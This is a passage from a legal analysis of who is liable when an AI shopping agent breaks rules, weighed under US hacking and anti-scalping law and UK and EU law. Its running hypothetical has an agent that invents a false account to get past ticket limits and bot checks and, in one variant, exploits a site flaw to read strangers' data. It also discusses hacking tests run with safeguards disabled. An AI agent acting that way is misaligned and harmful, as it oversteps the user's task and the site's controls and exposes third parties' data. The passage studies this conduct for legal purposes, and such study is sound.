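The seller would also struggle to prove $5,000 in losses from one customer's two extra tickets. A developer whose agents did this for thousands of customers could easily cause that much loss, but under the ruling the developer would not have accessed the website. The seller could therefore have no claim against the developer under this statute, while suing individual customers would cost more than it recovered.

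If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the requests come from the developer's machines, and the seller has a much better argument that the developer accessed the website. The seller could probably combine its losses from all the developer's customers. If the seller had written to the developer beforehand to refuse its agents, *Power Ventures* would support the claim. Under Wu's presumption, the developer would reply that it was acting for the user, but it would have only the user's rights, and she had no right to open a second account in an invented name.

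Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, a software company, on several legal theories may help the seller in either setting. Goldman considers the facts murky, but as he understands them, ticket brokers ran RMG's software themselves while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. He thinks courts may start examining how much help a developer gives after handing over its software. A developer that supplied disguised addresses or a way past the bot test would be giving more help than Perplexity appeared to give in Amazon's case.

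In variant A, where the agent exploits a flaw and reads other buyers' data, there is no longer any serious doubt that the access was unauthorized, because the seller had closed that part of its system to every customer. If the agent ran on the developer's servers, the developer is the natural defendant. If it ran in the user's browser, the August ruling suggests that the user is the defendant, even though she asked only for tickets and the developer's servers sent the instruction to exploit the flaw. A court that found this result unacceptable could apply the exception for developer control.

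Wu's rule doesn't clearly solve this problem. The agent was trying to complete the user's errand, so the developer was not pursuing its own purposes, and the platform could not rebut the presumption in the way Wu describes. Kerr's narrower version gives a better result. It allows a third party to use an account only as the holder's agent and within the task she delegated, and the task of buying a ticket does not include reading strangers' data.

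## Computer intrusion that nobody intended

In variant A, the agent exploits a flaw in the seller's site and reads other buyers' data. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly did this would be committing a crime under the CFAA, but finds the question harder when an AI agent does it while pursuing its assigned goal.

Section 1030(a)(2) punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization. Neither the user nor the developer wanted anyone's data. A court can decide whose access it was, as the Ninth Circuit did in Amazon's case, without finding that this person intended a break-in. The software chose the method, but it is not a person under the statute, and the law firm ZwillGen infers that it cannot have the required intent. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official quoted in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*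 (Tucker, 2026), thinks that even if an agent acts intentionally, it would be hard to attribute that intent to the company.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a user who tells her agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. Krook concludes that neither she nor the developer would be guilty. Across five scenarios with four possible culprits each, Krook finds one clear case of liability, ten that depend on what someone knew, intended or neglected, and nine with no liability. The count somewhat overstates the liability gap, because one of the four culprits is always the AI agent itself.

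### What the user meant to do

A prosecutor might argue that the user did intend to access the seller's computers, because she sent her agent there. On this reading, "intentionally" applies only to the access, and she need not have known that it was unauthorized.

Justice Department policy rejects this reading. Under the policy, prosecutors must be ready to show that the accused person knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, as Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. The policy doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs, but the Supreme Court generally presumes that a criminal statute requires knowledge of the facts that make the conduct wrongful. The user knew nothing about the flaw or the other buyers' data. Her position would be much worse if she had seen strangers' names and card details in the agent's progress report and told the agent to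 carry on.

The argument is no stronger against the developer. The company intended its software to visit shops, but nobody there knew what the agent was doing on this shop's site.

### Recklessness and the damage offenses

A person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. That is easier to prove than intention, and the CFAA uses it in section 1030(a)(5), which contains three offenses of damaging a computer:

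- (A) knowingly transmitting a program, code or command, and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorization;
- (B) intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization, and thereby recklessly causing damage; and
- (C) intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization, and thereby causing damage and loss, whether or not the defendant foresaw them.

In (B), recklessness applies only to the damage. The prosecutor still has to prove that the defendant intended the access, so the lower standard doesn't help convict someone who never meant to break in. (C) also requires intentional access.

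Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, are more optimistic about prosecution. They argue that a company could be reckless if it told a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, switched off its safeguards and left it with some connection to the internet. This description fits OpenAI's July 2026 test much better than it fits a shopping agent.

They rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991), about a graduate student whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. The appeals court held that he had to intend the access but not the damage. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas the developer of a shopping agent intended neither the access nor the damage.

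The other case, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), is closer to an ordinary product failure. Porsche's remote software update caused unintended damage to a vehicle's system, and the court found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent. But Porsche had at least chosen to send the update to that car, whereas no one at the developer chose to send an exploit to the ticket seller.

Variant A may not involve "damage". The statute defines damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information, and reading a file normally leaves it intact and available. If the exploit also crashed the ticket page, the seller could show damage but would still have to prove intentional access.

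Lawyers also disagree about what counts as reckless. Above the Law, a legal news site, compares OpenAI's test to a crash test, in which removing the brakes is not automatically a crime, and stresses that OpenAI meant to keep the model contained. The developer of a shopping agent can't say it meant to contain the agent, because it sends the agent to live websites on purpose, but it can point to the safeguards it left on. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they reduced any safeguard and who approved the decision, because a documented risk analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness.

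The user is an even less likely target. If she chose software whose maker advertised that it could get past bot checks, she arguably accepted a risk that it would break the seller's rules. That doesn't mean she consciously accepted a risk that it would read strangers' data.

### Deliberate ignorance

Courts sometimes treat a person who avoids the truth as if she knew it, under a doctrine called willful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

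A user who gives her agent a task and closes her laptop meets neither condition for willful blindness, since she has no reason to suspect a break-in. A developer would come closer if its logs kept showing break-ins and it responded by deleting the logs. Willful blindness could then help prove that the developer knew its agents lacked authorization, but it would not by itself prove that the developer intended the access, because the doctrine substitutes for knowledge, not intent.

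### Acting through an innocent instrument

A person can commit a crime through someone who is unaware of it. Krook retells the old English case of *Saunders & Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. Unaware of the poison, she ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder even though his wife had given the child the apple.

The federal version is 18 U.S.C. section 2(b), which punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offense if he or another person had done it directly. The rule fits software well because whatever carries out the act needs no guilty mind. If the user had told her agent to break in and copy the buyers' data, she would be as guilty as if she had typed the commands herself.

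But to convict the person behind the instrument under section 2(b), the prosecutor has to show that the person willfully caused the act and had the mental state the underlying offense requires. The user who asked for six tickets doesn't meet this test, even if she added "whatever it takes", unless she meant those words to include hacking.

Whether the developer willfully caused the break-ins depends on how the behavior arose. If its engineers had instructed the agent to exploit security flaws whenever a checkout failed, they would have willfully caused the break-ins even without knowing who the victims would be. If they had rewarded the model in training for completing purchases and it learned to use exploits as a side effect, they probably would not have. The hardest case is in between, where the engineers noticed the exploits and kept the model because it completed more purchases. A prosecutor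 would then have some evidence that they wanted the break-ins, or at least accepted them, but accepting a risk is closer to recklessness than to willfulness.

*Ryanair v. Booking Holdings* extended civil liability in a similar way. Ryanair accused Booking of taking data from the part of its website behind a login. Booking replied that the CFAA applied only to whoever directly performed the access, but the court held that a party that directs, induces or controls another's violation may also be liable. Schwarz, in *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, reports that a jury accepted this theory against Booking.com, but the verdict was overturned because Ryanair had not met the $5,000 loss threshold. Schwarz thinks the theory applies directly to users who direct AI agents. That seems right for a user who directs the break-in. In variant A, however, nobody directed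 it. The theory also requires a violation by someone else, and software cannot commit one because it is not a person.

### Accomplices and conspirators

Section 2(a) of the same statute punishes people who aid and abet a crime. An accomplice must know what the offense is and intend to help bring it about. Someone must also have committed the offense, and in variant A neither the user nor the developer has, so neither can be the other's accomplice.

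A user who deliberately sends her agent to steal data commits an offense with a tool the developer supplied. But a company that sells the same product to millions of people doesn't ordinarily share the purposes of the few who abuse it. In the civil case *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies did not aid a terrorist attack merely by knowing that terrorists were among their users.

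Conspiracy requires at least two people to agree to commit an offense, with the intent that the offense requires. The user and the developer agreed on a service for buying tickets. The user's instructions to her agent are not an agreement with another person. American law can hold conspirators responsible for further crimes that their partners foreseeably commit, but they must first have agreed on some crime.

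Krook treats an accomplice's foresight of a possible further crime as enough to make him guilty of it under English law. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foresight is only evidence of intention. A user who knowingly let her agent open a false account would therefore not be guilty of the data theft just because she foresaw that it might happen.

### What a company knows after repeated incidents

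An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* stresses that the company's guilt depends on "the wrongful intent of specific employees". Prosecutors can sometimes combine what several employees knew, as an appeals court allowed in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). But combining their knowledge doesn't produce an intention that none of them had. English law has traditionally been narrower. Krook explains that where an offense requires a mental state, a senior person who represents the company's "controlling mind and will" must have had it.

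Still, the incidents of summer 2026 have made it harder for companies to plead ignorance. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it didn't know they might. After a second, third or fourth incident, he would treat the next company as having acted at least knowingly. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment with a confession in it if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

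Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the CFAA as it now stands. His view fits the statute better than Kajunju's. Kajunju shows that a developer knows what its agents can do, but a prosecutor has to prove that the developer knew what made a particular access unauthorized. A carmaker also knows that some of its cars will kill people, and the law generally treats this as knowledge of a risk.

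The prosecutor's best reply is that the law often treats practical certainty as knowledge. A developer whose agents run enough errands may be practically certain that one of them will break into a computer somewhere. But this reasoning would make any manufacturer large enough to predict its accidents a knowing wrongdoer. It is more persuasive if the developer knows about a specific flaw, can fix it cheaply and keeps selling the agent without doing so.

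Prosecutors have shown little interest in bringing such a case. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 told the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to access computers illegally. But according to Tucker, FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue those who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general consensus that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not violate the CFAA, partly because no human decided to break in.

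### Private claims and the exception for software design

Section 1030(g) lets people who suffer damage or loss from a CFAA violation sue for compensation. The buyers whose data the agent read would face a lower burden of proof than a prosecutor, but they would still have to prove a violation, including the required mental state.

The subsection's last sentence, which Congress added in 2001, is an obstacle for anyone suing an AI developer. It bars actions under the subsection for the "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". In 1999, in *Shaw v. Toshiba*, a federal court in Texas had let laptop buyers sue Toshiba under the CFAA over faulty code in its floppy disk controllers, and Toshiba had settled for about $2.1 billion.

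The exception seems to cover the most natural complaint in variant A, that the developer carelessly built an agent without adequate limits. It doesn't mention reckless design, and it may not cover negligent operation, such as leaving an agent running on the developer's servers after an alarm. But a plaintiff who avoids the exception on either ground still has to show that the developer violated the CFAA, and carelessness is not enough for any of the offenses described above.

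Cohen and colleagues suggest that section 1030(g) might support claims based on "recklessness or foreseeability". Foreseeability alone seems very close to negligence, so the exception would probably defeat a claim that the developer should have foreseen its agent's hacking and designed it better. They write that, as of August 2026, no court had ruled on how the CFAA applies to advanced AI models, so the exception is untested for AI agents. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

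The exception applies only to claims under the CFAA. It doesn't stop the buyers from suing the developer for ordinary negligence under state law.

### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 states its mental elements more explicitly. Under section 1, a person commits an offense if he causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, the access is unauthorized, and he knows at the time that it is. He doesn't need to have any particular data in mind. The user and the developer both arguably cause computers to perform functions, and the user intends access to the seller's ticket pages. But neither knows of any unauthorized access, so neither commits the section 1 offense.

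Section 3 covers unauthorized acts that impair a computer, hinder access to data or make data less reliable. Doing an act includes causing it, which could cover acts done through software. The defendant must know that the act is unauthorized, and must either intend one of these effects or be reckless about it. Recklessness about the consequences is therefore not enough if the defendant knew nothing of the intrusion, as under section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the American statute. An agent that only reads data may not have impaired anything.

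Section 3A targets suppliers and has no direct equivalent in the CFAA provisions on access and damage. It punishes anyone who makes or supplies an article intending it for use in a computer misuse offense, or who supplies an article believing it is likely to be used to commit or assist such an offense. An "article" includes a program, so an AI agent could qualify. A developer that sold an agent to known data thieves would be at risk.

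The developer in variant A would probably not be guilty of the supply offense. It may believe that a few of its agents will break into websites without believing that its product is likely to be used in a crime. More fundamentally, the developer would have to expect someone to commit another computer misuse offense, and nobody commits the section 1 offense if the agent breaks in without any person knowing.

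### Judging conduct by objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a law that makes liability depend on intention may give people who use AI an immunity they would not otherwise have. Their general solution is to use objective standards instead. A court could ascribe to a program the intentions that a reasonable person would infer from its behavior, or ask whether the behavior met a standard of reasonable care. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would then be responsible.

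This would remove the legal advantage a company gains by using software instead of an employee. If a company sent an employee to buy tickets and he broke into the seller's database to get them, the company could be liable for his intentional wrong. It shouldn't face less liability because software committed the same break-in. Ohm's exercise of substituting "employee" for "agent" relies on the same intuition.

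The proposal is more convincing as a basis for compensation than for criminal punishment. A court that attributes an intention to the software and punishes the user for it is punishing someone who meant no harm and may not even have been careless. Compensation can reasonably depend on how people ought to behave, but criminal punishment usually expresses blame for a choice.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, nonetheless proposed moving American criminal law in this direction when they announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had earlier described plans to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a lower standard for developers,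 who would face criminal and civil liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack.

"Should have known" is an objective standard, and a developer whose agents had already broken into websites would struggle to convince a court that it had no reason to know of the risk. The ticket buyer would probably escape liability, because she did not recklessly deploy anything. But if the report describes the bill correctly, a careless developer could face criminal penalties, which are much harsher than Ayres and Balkin's argument requires.

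Ohm's own proposals concentrate on civil claims. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. He would reserve strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for serious physical injury or death. The buyers in variant A could benefit from the first proposal but not the second.

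### The user as the keeper of a dangerous animal

Another proposal is to treat the user like the keeper of a dangerous animal. Under the traditional common law rule, someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, even if she was careful and intended no harm. The keeper of a dog is strictly liable only if she knew that her dog was abnormally dangerous.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, applied the tiger comparison to AI companies when he spoke to Tucker. He said an owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for harm she didn't intend, because she knew what the tiger could do. He was unsure whether AI models are really like tigers in unlocked cages. Krook would similarly hold users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge.

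The rule has some appeal for variant A. The user chose to use the agent and receives the tickets, while the other buyers had no say. She may also be easier to find than the employee who made a particular training decision. And a victim would not have to prove what anyone was thinking.

But a shopping agent is more like a dog than a tiger, because it usually behaves well. If it circumvents a restriction on at most one errand in 200, the illustrative ceiling used earlier, a user who sends it on 20 errands a year would see this at most once every ten years on average, if she noticed it at all. Break-ins would presumably be much rarer. She can hardly foresee a rare kind of misbehavior that she has never seen, and she wouldn't learn from news reports about hacking tests that her shopping agent might do the same.

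Strict liability doesn't always require foresight, and its supporters could say that the user should pay simply because she benefited from using the agent. Even so, she can do little to prevent the next break-in except stop using it, while the developer has much more control over the safeguards that restrain it. The case for making the user pay becomes stronger once she knows her agent has broken into a website and sends it shopping again without changing anything.

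## Anti-scalping laws and ticket-buying agents

Prosecutors struggle to apply hacking law to AI agents because they have to prove what somebody intended. The main American statute on ticket buying, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act (BOTS Act), does not require proof of intent for its central ban. Congress passed it in 2016 to stop scalpers, who buy tickets in bulk and resell them at a markup. But its wording closely fits the ticket example, and it makes no exception for a buyer who only wants to take her family to a concert.

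### What the BOTS Act forbids

The Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Unfair and deceptive acts and practices relating to circumvention*, forbids getting round a ticket seller's controls. It separately forbids selling tickets that somebody obtained that way. To prove circumvention, the government has to show that:

1. a person
2. circumvented
3. a security measure, access control system or other technological control on a website or online service,
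4. which the ticket issuer uses to enforce posted purchase limits or to protect posted rules on ordering tickets,
5. for a concert, play, game or similar event that is open to the public, in a venue that holds more than 200 people.

Kelley Drye's *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, a law firm's commentary, calls this language quite broad and notes that the control doesn't have to be particularly robust. But the control must back up a limit or rule that the seller has posted, so the Act doesn't cover an unposted cap or a posted one that no technology enforces. A test for automated buyers, for example, is covered only if the seller uses it to back up a posted limit or rule.

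The circumvention ban doesn't mention knowledge or intent. The ban on sales does mention knowledge, which suggests that Congress left it out of the circumvention ban on purpose. A buyer could answer that "circumvent," which the statute doesn't define, implies trying to get past something, so nobody can circumvent a control she has never heard of.

A person who sells or offers to sell an illegally obtained ticket violates the Act if she took part directly in the circumvention, had the ability to control it, or knew or should have known about it. She doesn't have to make a profit.

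The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces the Act. State attorneys general can also sue on behalf of their residents to stop violations or obtain damages and restitution. The Act creates no criminal offense. It also gives ticket sellers and fans no express right to sue, so the seller in the ticket example would have to persuade a government agency to act or rely on another law.

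The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation, according to Alston & Bird (2025), and the government normally adjusts this maximum for inflation. To collect a penalty under the FTC Act, the agency must prove that the defendant had "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive and that a rule prohibited it. The FTC doesn't need this proof to obtain an order against future violations.

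### *FTC v. Key Investment Group*

In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group and several related ticket brokers in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) sets out the allegations. The FTC alleged that the brokers created, bought or otherwise obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts, using thousands of invented names, addresses and phone numbers, and services that made their purchases seem to come from many IP addresses. It also alleged that they bought more than 107,000 tickets in 14 months and that their resales brought in about $5.7 million.

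For one Taylor Swift concert in March 2023, they bought 273 tickets through 49 accounts. The limit was six tickets, and the accounts bought fewer than six each on average, so perhaps no single account broke it. The alleged offense was making one buyer look like 49. The agent in the ticket example does the same thing on a much smaller scale if it buys four tickets through the user's account and two through the false one.

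The brokers argued that the BOTS Act, as its acronym suggests, applies only to people who use bots, and that they hadn't used any. Judge George Russell rejected this argument in an opinion filed on April 29, 2026. The law's operative text applies to "any person" and never mentions bots, and a statute's name can't narrow what its text covers. Senators Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the law, and Ben Ray Luján, who supported it, had also argued in a brief that it isn't limited to people who use bots. They saw the root problem as cheating by scalpers, with or without software.

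Liability under the Act depends on whether somebody got around a control, so courts don't have to decide whether a personal AI agent is a bot. A user can't escape the Act by showing that her software reasons about each page instead of running a script, and the government doesn't help its case by showing that the software is automated.

The ruling decided only a motion to dismiss. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a violation, so the FTC still has to prove them. The brokers also argued that Ticketmaster had tolerated and even encouraged what they did. The judge replied that whether the Act applies doesn't depend on how vigorously a ticket issuer enforces its policies, but he left the question of encouragement for a later stage.

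He also refused to rule out civil penalties. The FTC had alleged that the brokers knew about the Act, followed the agency's enforcement of it and received warnings from their suppliers. One of them, Taylor Kurth, had signed a consent decree with Washington State in 2018 over his use of software to get past Ticketmaster's controls. Few consumers would have left this much evidence that they knew about the law.

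Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al* reports that in May 2026 the FTC asked the judge to reconsider his refusal to end a constitutional challenge to the case, contending that he had never addressed the agency's main argument.

### Other brokers, and Ticketmaster itself

The FTC brought its first three BOTS Act cases at once in 2021, more than four years after the law passed. The cases were against ticket brokers who had used automated buying software, programs that hid their internet addresses, and hundreds of fictitious accounts and credit cards. According to the FTC, the brokers agreed to pay $3.7 million in penalties.

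Enforcement picked up after a presidential order in March 2025 told the FTC to prioritize it. In July 2026 Elite Events and Tickets, a Georgia broker, agreed to pay $300,000 (Sicurella, 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*). In October the government sued REPS & Company, a San Diego broker, alleging that it illegally bought 18.5 million tickets, including 7,624 for one Beyoncé show (Stereogum, 2026, *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets*).

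These defendants were all resellers, but the FTC's most ambitious case is against Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster. In September 2025, the agency and seven states sued the companies, accusing them of letting brokers exceed ticket limits and then earning fees when the brokers resold the tickets on Ticketmaster's own site. One of the main allegations is that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and bought 246,407 tickets (Sanchez, 2026, *Ticketmaster Faces Legal Challenge from FTC and Florida Over Ticket Pricing*).

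Live Nation (2026) replied that Ticketmaster provides a marketplace and doesn't sell the tickets other people list there. It also argued that the government had not connected any particular ticket to the circumvention of any specific control.

The FTC's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) answers both points, and three of its arguments would matter for AI agents. One concerns what counts as a control. The FTC reads "circumvent" to mean simply "get around". Ticketmaster's purchase page has a ticket-quantity menu that stops at the limit, and the FTC argues that using extra accounts to buy more is enough to count as circumventing a control. The other controls it lists are account verification, a box that buyers tick to accept the limit, and a system that blocks repeated purchases from one internet address.

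This reading is very broad. It would also cover a father who gets round the menu by opening a second account by hand to seat six relatives. In the ticket example, the second account would be enough to show circumvention, so the seller wouldn't need its bot test.

Ticketmaster's position also implied that brokers hadn't circumvented anything if it had allowed them to exceed the limits. The FTC responded that the Act protects the limits a seller posts, even if the seller privately grants exceptions. It contrasted the Act with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 copyright law that defines circumvention as getting past a measure without the copyright owner's authority. The BOTS Act's text doesn't include that condition. If the FTC is right, authorization helps a developer much less under the BOTS Act than under the CFAA. Even if a ticket seller invited an agent onto its site and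 quietly let it open extra accounts, each purchase over the posted limit could still be a violation.

The government's view of "ability to control" may affect users of AI agents most. The government argues that Ticketmaster could control the brokers' purchases because it could identify their accounts and cancel the excess orders. Many users of AI agents can also stop a purchase or cancel it afterwards.

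On September 28, 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case. According to Sanchez, the judge found the allegations about purchase limits sufficient for this stage but did not decide whether they were true. Houghton's *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026) reports that Live Nation filed an amended answer with 12 defenses on October 29, and that the government asked the judge to strike ten of them on November 19. It also reports that the FTC wants a trial in April 2028, while Live Nation wants one in October 2028.

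Live Nation says the case turns the Act against the companies it is meant to support. *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* (Houghton, 2026) describes the company's argument that a seller with no purchase limits and no defenses against bots could never be liable, since there would be nothing to circumvent. Punishing sellers whenever somebody beats their defenses would therefore encourage them to drop those defenses.

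Live Nation is right that a seller that sets no ticket limits faces no risk under the Act. Its warning is less convincing because a seller isn't liable just because someone gets around its limits. The seller must also sell the tickets obtained that way, and must have known about the circumvention, had reason to know about it or been able to control it. A ticket seller that discovers an AI agent's false account and cancels the extra tickets isn't at risk, but it might be liable if it notices thousands of these accounts and takes a fee each time a user resells a ticket.

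### Whether a toolmaker circumvents

Since software is not a person, either the user or the developer must have done the circumventing in the ticket example. The Ninth Circuit held in Amazon's case that the customer, not Perplexity, had entered the store. A court could likewise hold that the user did the circumventing, because she sent the agent to buy tickets and it was her tool.

But entering a website is a different act from getting around its controls. The user chose to go to the seller's site, while the developer's system came up with inventing a customer, which she didn't choose. If circumvention means getting around a control, the case that the developer did it is at least as strong as the case that the user did.

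The Act's wording supports both sides. Under its exception for security research, it is not unlawful "to create or use" software for certain purposes, such as finding flaws in a ticket seller's controls. Congress would hardly have needed this exception for creating software if doing so could never violate the Act. In *Key Investment Group*, Judge Russell also mentioned "humans who write the code behind the 'bots'" among those who could cause the harm the law addresses. But he was explaining why the Act isn't limited to bots, and nobody had asked him to decide whether programmers are liable.

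However, the BOTS Act's ban covers only circumventing. In the DMCA, Congress also wanted to stop people from supplying tools, so it wrote a separate ban on making and selling them. In the Live Nation case, the FTC treats the DMCA's additional words as evidence of what the BOTS Act leaves out, and the same reasoning would help a toolmaker here. Congress may also have included the exception only as a precaution, because a security researcher usually runs the software she writes.

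Before the BOTS Act existed, Ticketmaster sued RMG Technologies for supplying ticket brokers with software that got past its CAPTCHA, a test that asks visitors to type distorted letters to prove they are human. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007), a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction against RMG. The court thought Ticketmaster would probably win its claims for breach of its terms of use, copyright infringement, and supplying a circumvention tool under the DMCA. The CFAA claim was weaker because Ticketmaster hadn't shown that RMG caused the required $5,000 in losses.

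The DMCA claim is harder to apply to a general shopping agent. That law bans a tool if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the maker markets it for circumvention. RMG's software existed to buy tickets in bulk. An agent that also orders groceries and books dentist appointments has plenty of other uses, but it could still fall under the ban if its developer advertises that it can defeat bot checks, as Browser Use did.

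The defendants in *United States v. Lowson*, known as the Wiseguy case after their company, built and ran their own ticket-buying software. In 2010 a grand jury in New Jersey charged them with wire fraud and CFAA offenses. The company had hired programmers in Bulgaria to write software that solved CAPTCHAs and posed as thousands of individual buyers. According to the indictment, the company obtained about 1.5 million tickets and made more than $25 million in profit. The judge refused to dismiss the charges. The owners, Kenneth Lowson and Kristofer Kirsch, and the company's chief American programmer, Joel Stevenson, all pleaded guilty and received probation.

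Stevenson's plea shows that a programmer can be guilty along with the people who profit, but he worked inside the business and knew what the software was for. Wire fraud requires an intent to deceive. Wiseguy's software and the ticket agent both presented one buyer as several, but people had planned the deception only at Wiseguy. Because the defendants pleaded guilty, no appeals court examined the theory, and *Van Buren* has since narrowed the CFAA.

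Most developers of AI agents fall between RMG and Wiseguy. They sell a product to customers, but their servers also determine each step it takes. The argument that a developer itself circumvents a ticket site's controls is strongest when the agent works in a cloud browser, because the developer's machines then enter the false name and complete the bot test. It is weakest when another firm downloads a published model and builds a ticket buyer with it.

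The FTC can also accuse a toolmaker, under the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, of giving others the means to break the law. In 2024 it used this theory against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews, but it set the order aside in December 2025. Christopher Mufarrige, the agency's director of consumer protection, explained the reversal in a March 2026 speech, *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026). He objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner" and noted that the complaint alleged neither that the product was inherently deceptive nor that Rytr had reason to know that any particular customer would use it illegally.

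That reasoning protects a developer whose agent might conceivably open a false account, but it would give less protection to a developer that ticket sellers had repeatedly told about false accounts. One precedent that Mufarrige cites upheld an order against a trademark owner that had learned from complaints how licensees were using its mark to deceive buyers. The precedent isn't an exact match, because the ticket buyer doesn't plan to break the law and the violation originates in the developer's own software.

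### Laws that name the software

Some states' laws cover toolmakers. California prohibits intentionally using or selling software to bypass a control that ensures a fair ticket-buying process, so a developer who sells such software can violate the law without buying a ticket.

New York's law covers "ticket purchasing software", meaning software that bypasses a ticket site's security measures or purchase controls, on its own or with human help. The law penalizes anyone who knowingly uses such software, as well as anyone who intentionally keeps an interest in it or controls its operation. The developer of a cloud agent literally controls its operation.

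Both laws, however, depend on a person's state of mind. The user thought she was using a shopping assistant, so she did not knowingly use software that bypasses controls. The developer intentionally sells and operates the assistant, but it can say that it never intended the bypass. New York's definition is also hard to apply to software that usually buys tickets legitimately. If one errand in several hundred involves a false account, it isn't clear whether the product is ticket purchasing software all the time, only on that errand, or not at all. A court would find the question easier if the developer had learned of the behavior and left it in place.

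A bill in the U.S. Senate, the MAIN Event Ticketing Act, would bring federal law closer to these statutes. *Senate Report 119-57* explains that the bill would expressly prohibit using automated software that bypasses a ticket seller's controls, and would require sellers to have such controls. The bill's text would make it unlawful "to use or cause to be used" an application that circumvents posted rules to buy tickets. A developer whose servers run the agent would probably be using it. The user would also be using it or causing its use, and the new wording does not require that she know what the agent does.

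### Profit as a condition in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Breaching of Limits on Ticket Sales Regulations 2018 make it a crime to use software with the intention of obtaining more tickets than the seller allows and with a view to someone's financial gain. The regulations cover sporting, cultural and recreational events in the United Kingdom, and a court in England and Wales can impose an unlimited fine.

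The British user who buys six tickets for her family is therefore safe for two separate reasons. She didn't know about the limit, so she can't have intended to exceed it, and she wanted to go to the concert, not to make money. An American user who made the same purchase with the same software could, at least in theory, face an FTC claim.

The developer's position is less certain because it operates for profit. But the regulations were meant to stop touts from profiting on resale, and it would be a stretch to count an ordinary subscription fee as that kind of gain. The developer would also have to intend to exceed the limit.

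British prosecutors have relied on fraud law for the most serious cases. In 2020 a jury in Leeds convicted two ticket touts, Peter Hunter and David Smith, of fraudulent trading after they had used bots and many false identities to buy tickets. Fraud requires dishonesty, and no one in the ticket example was dishonest.

The European Union's rule applies to the resale of tickets rather than their purchase. Since May 2022, the EU's list of commercial practices that are always unfair has included reselling event tickets to consumers if the trader acquired them using automated means to get around a purchase limit or other purchase rules. The rule doesn't refer to the trader's knowledge, so a dealer whose AI agent exceeded the limit without being told to would have trouble using ignorance as a defense.

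A trader is someone acting for business purposes, so most people who sell a spare ticket are not traders. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Kamenova* (2018) that posting eight advertisements on a sales website did not by itself make a woman a trader. National courts must consider whether the sales were organized, regular and intended to make a profit, among other factors. A user who resells two tickets once would almost certainly be outside the ban.

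### One family and a broker

The user's agent and Key Investment Group's staff both opened accounts under false names to buy more tickets than the seller allowed one customer. Read literally, the American Act treats the two alike. It sets no minimum number of tickets, and the FTC states in its guidance that buying under fake identities to exceed a limit is illegal.

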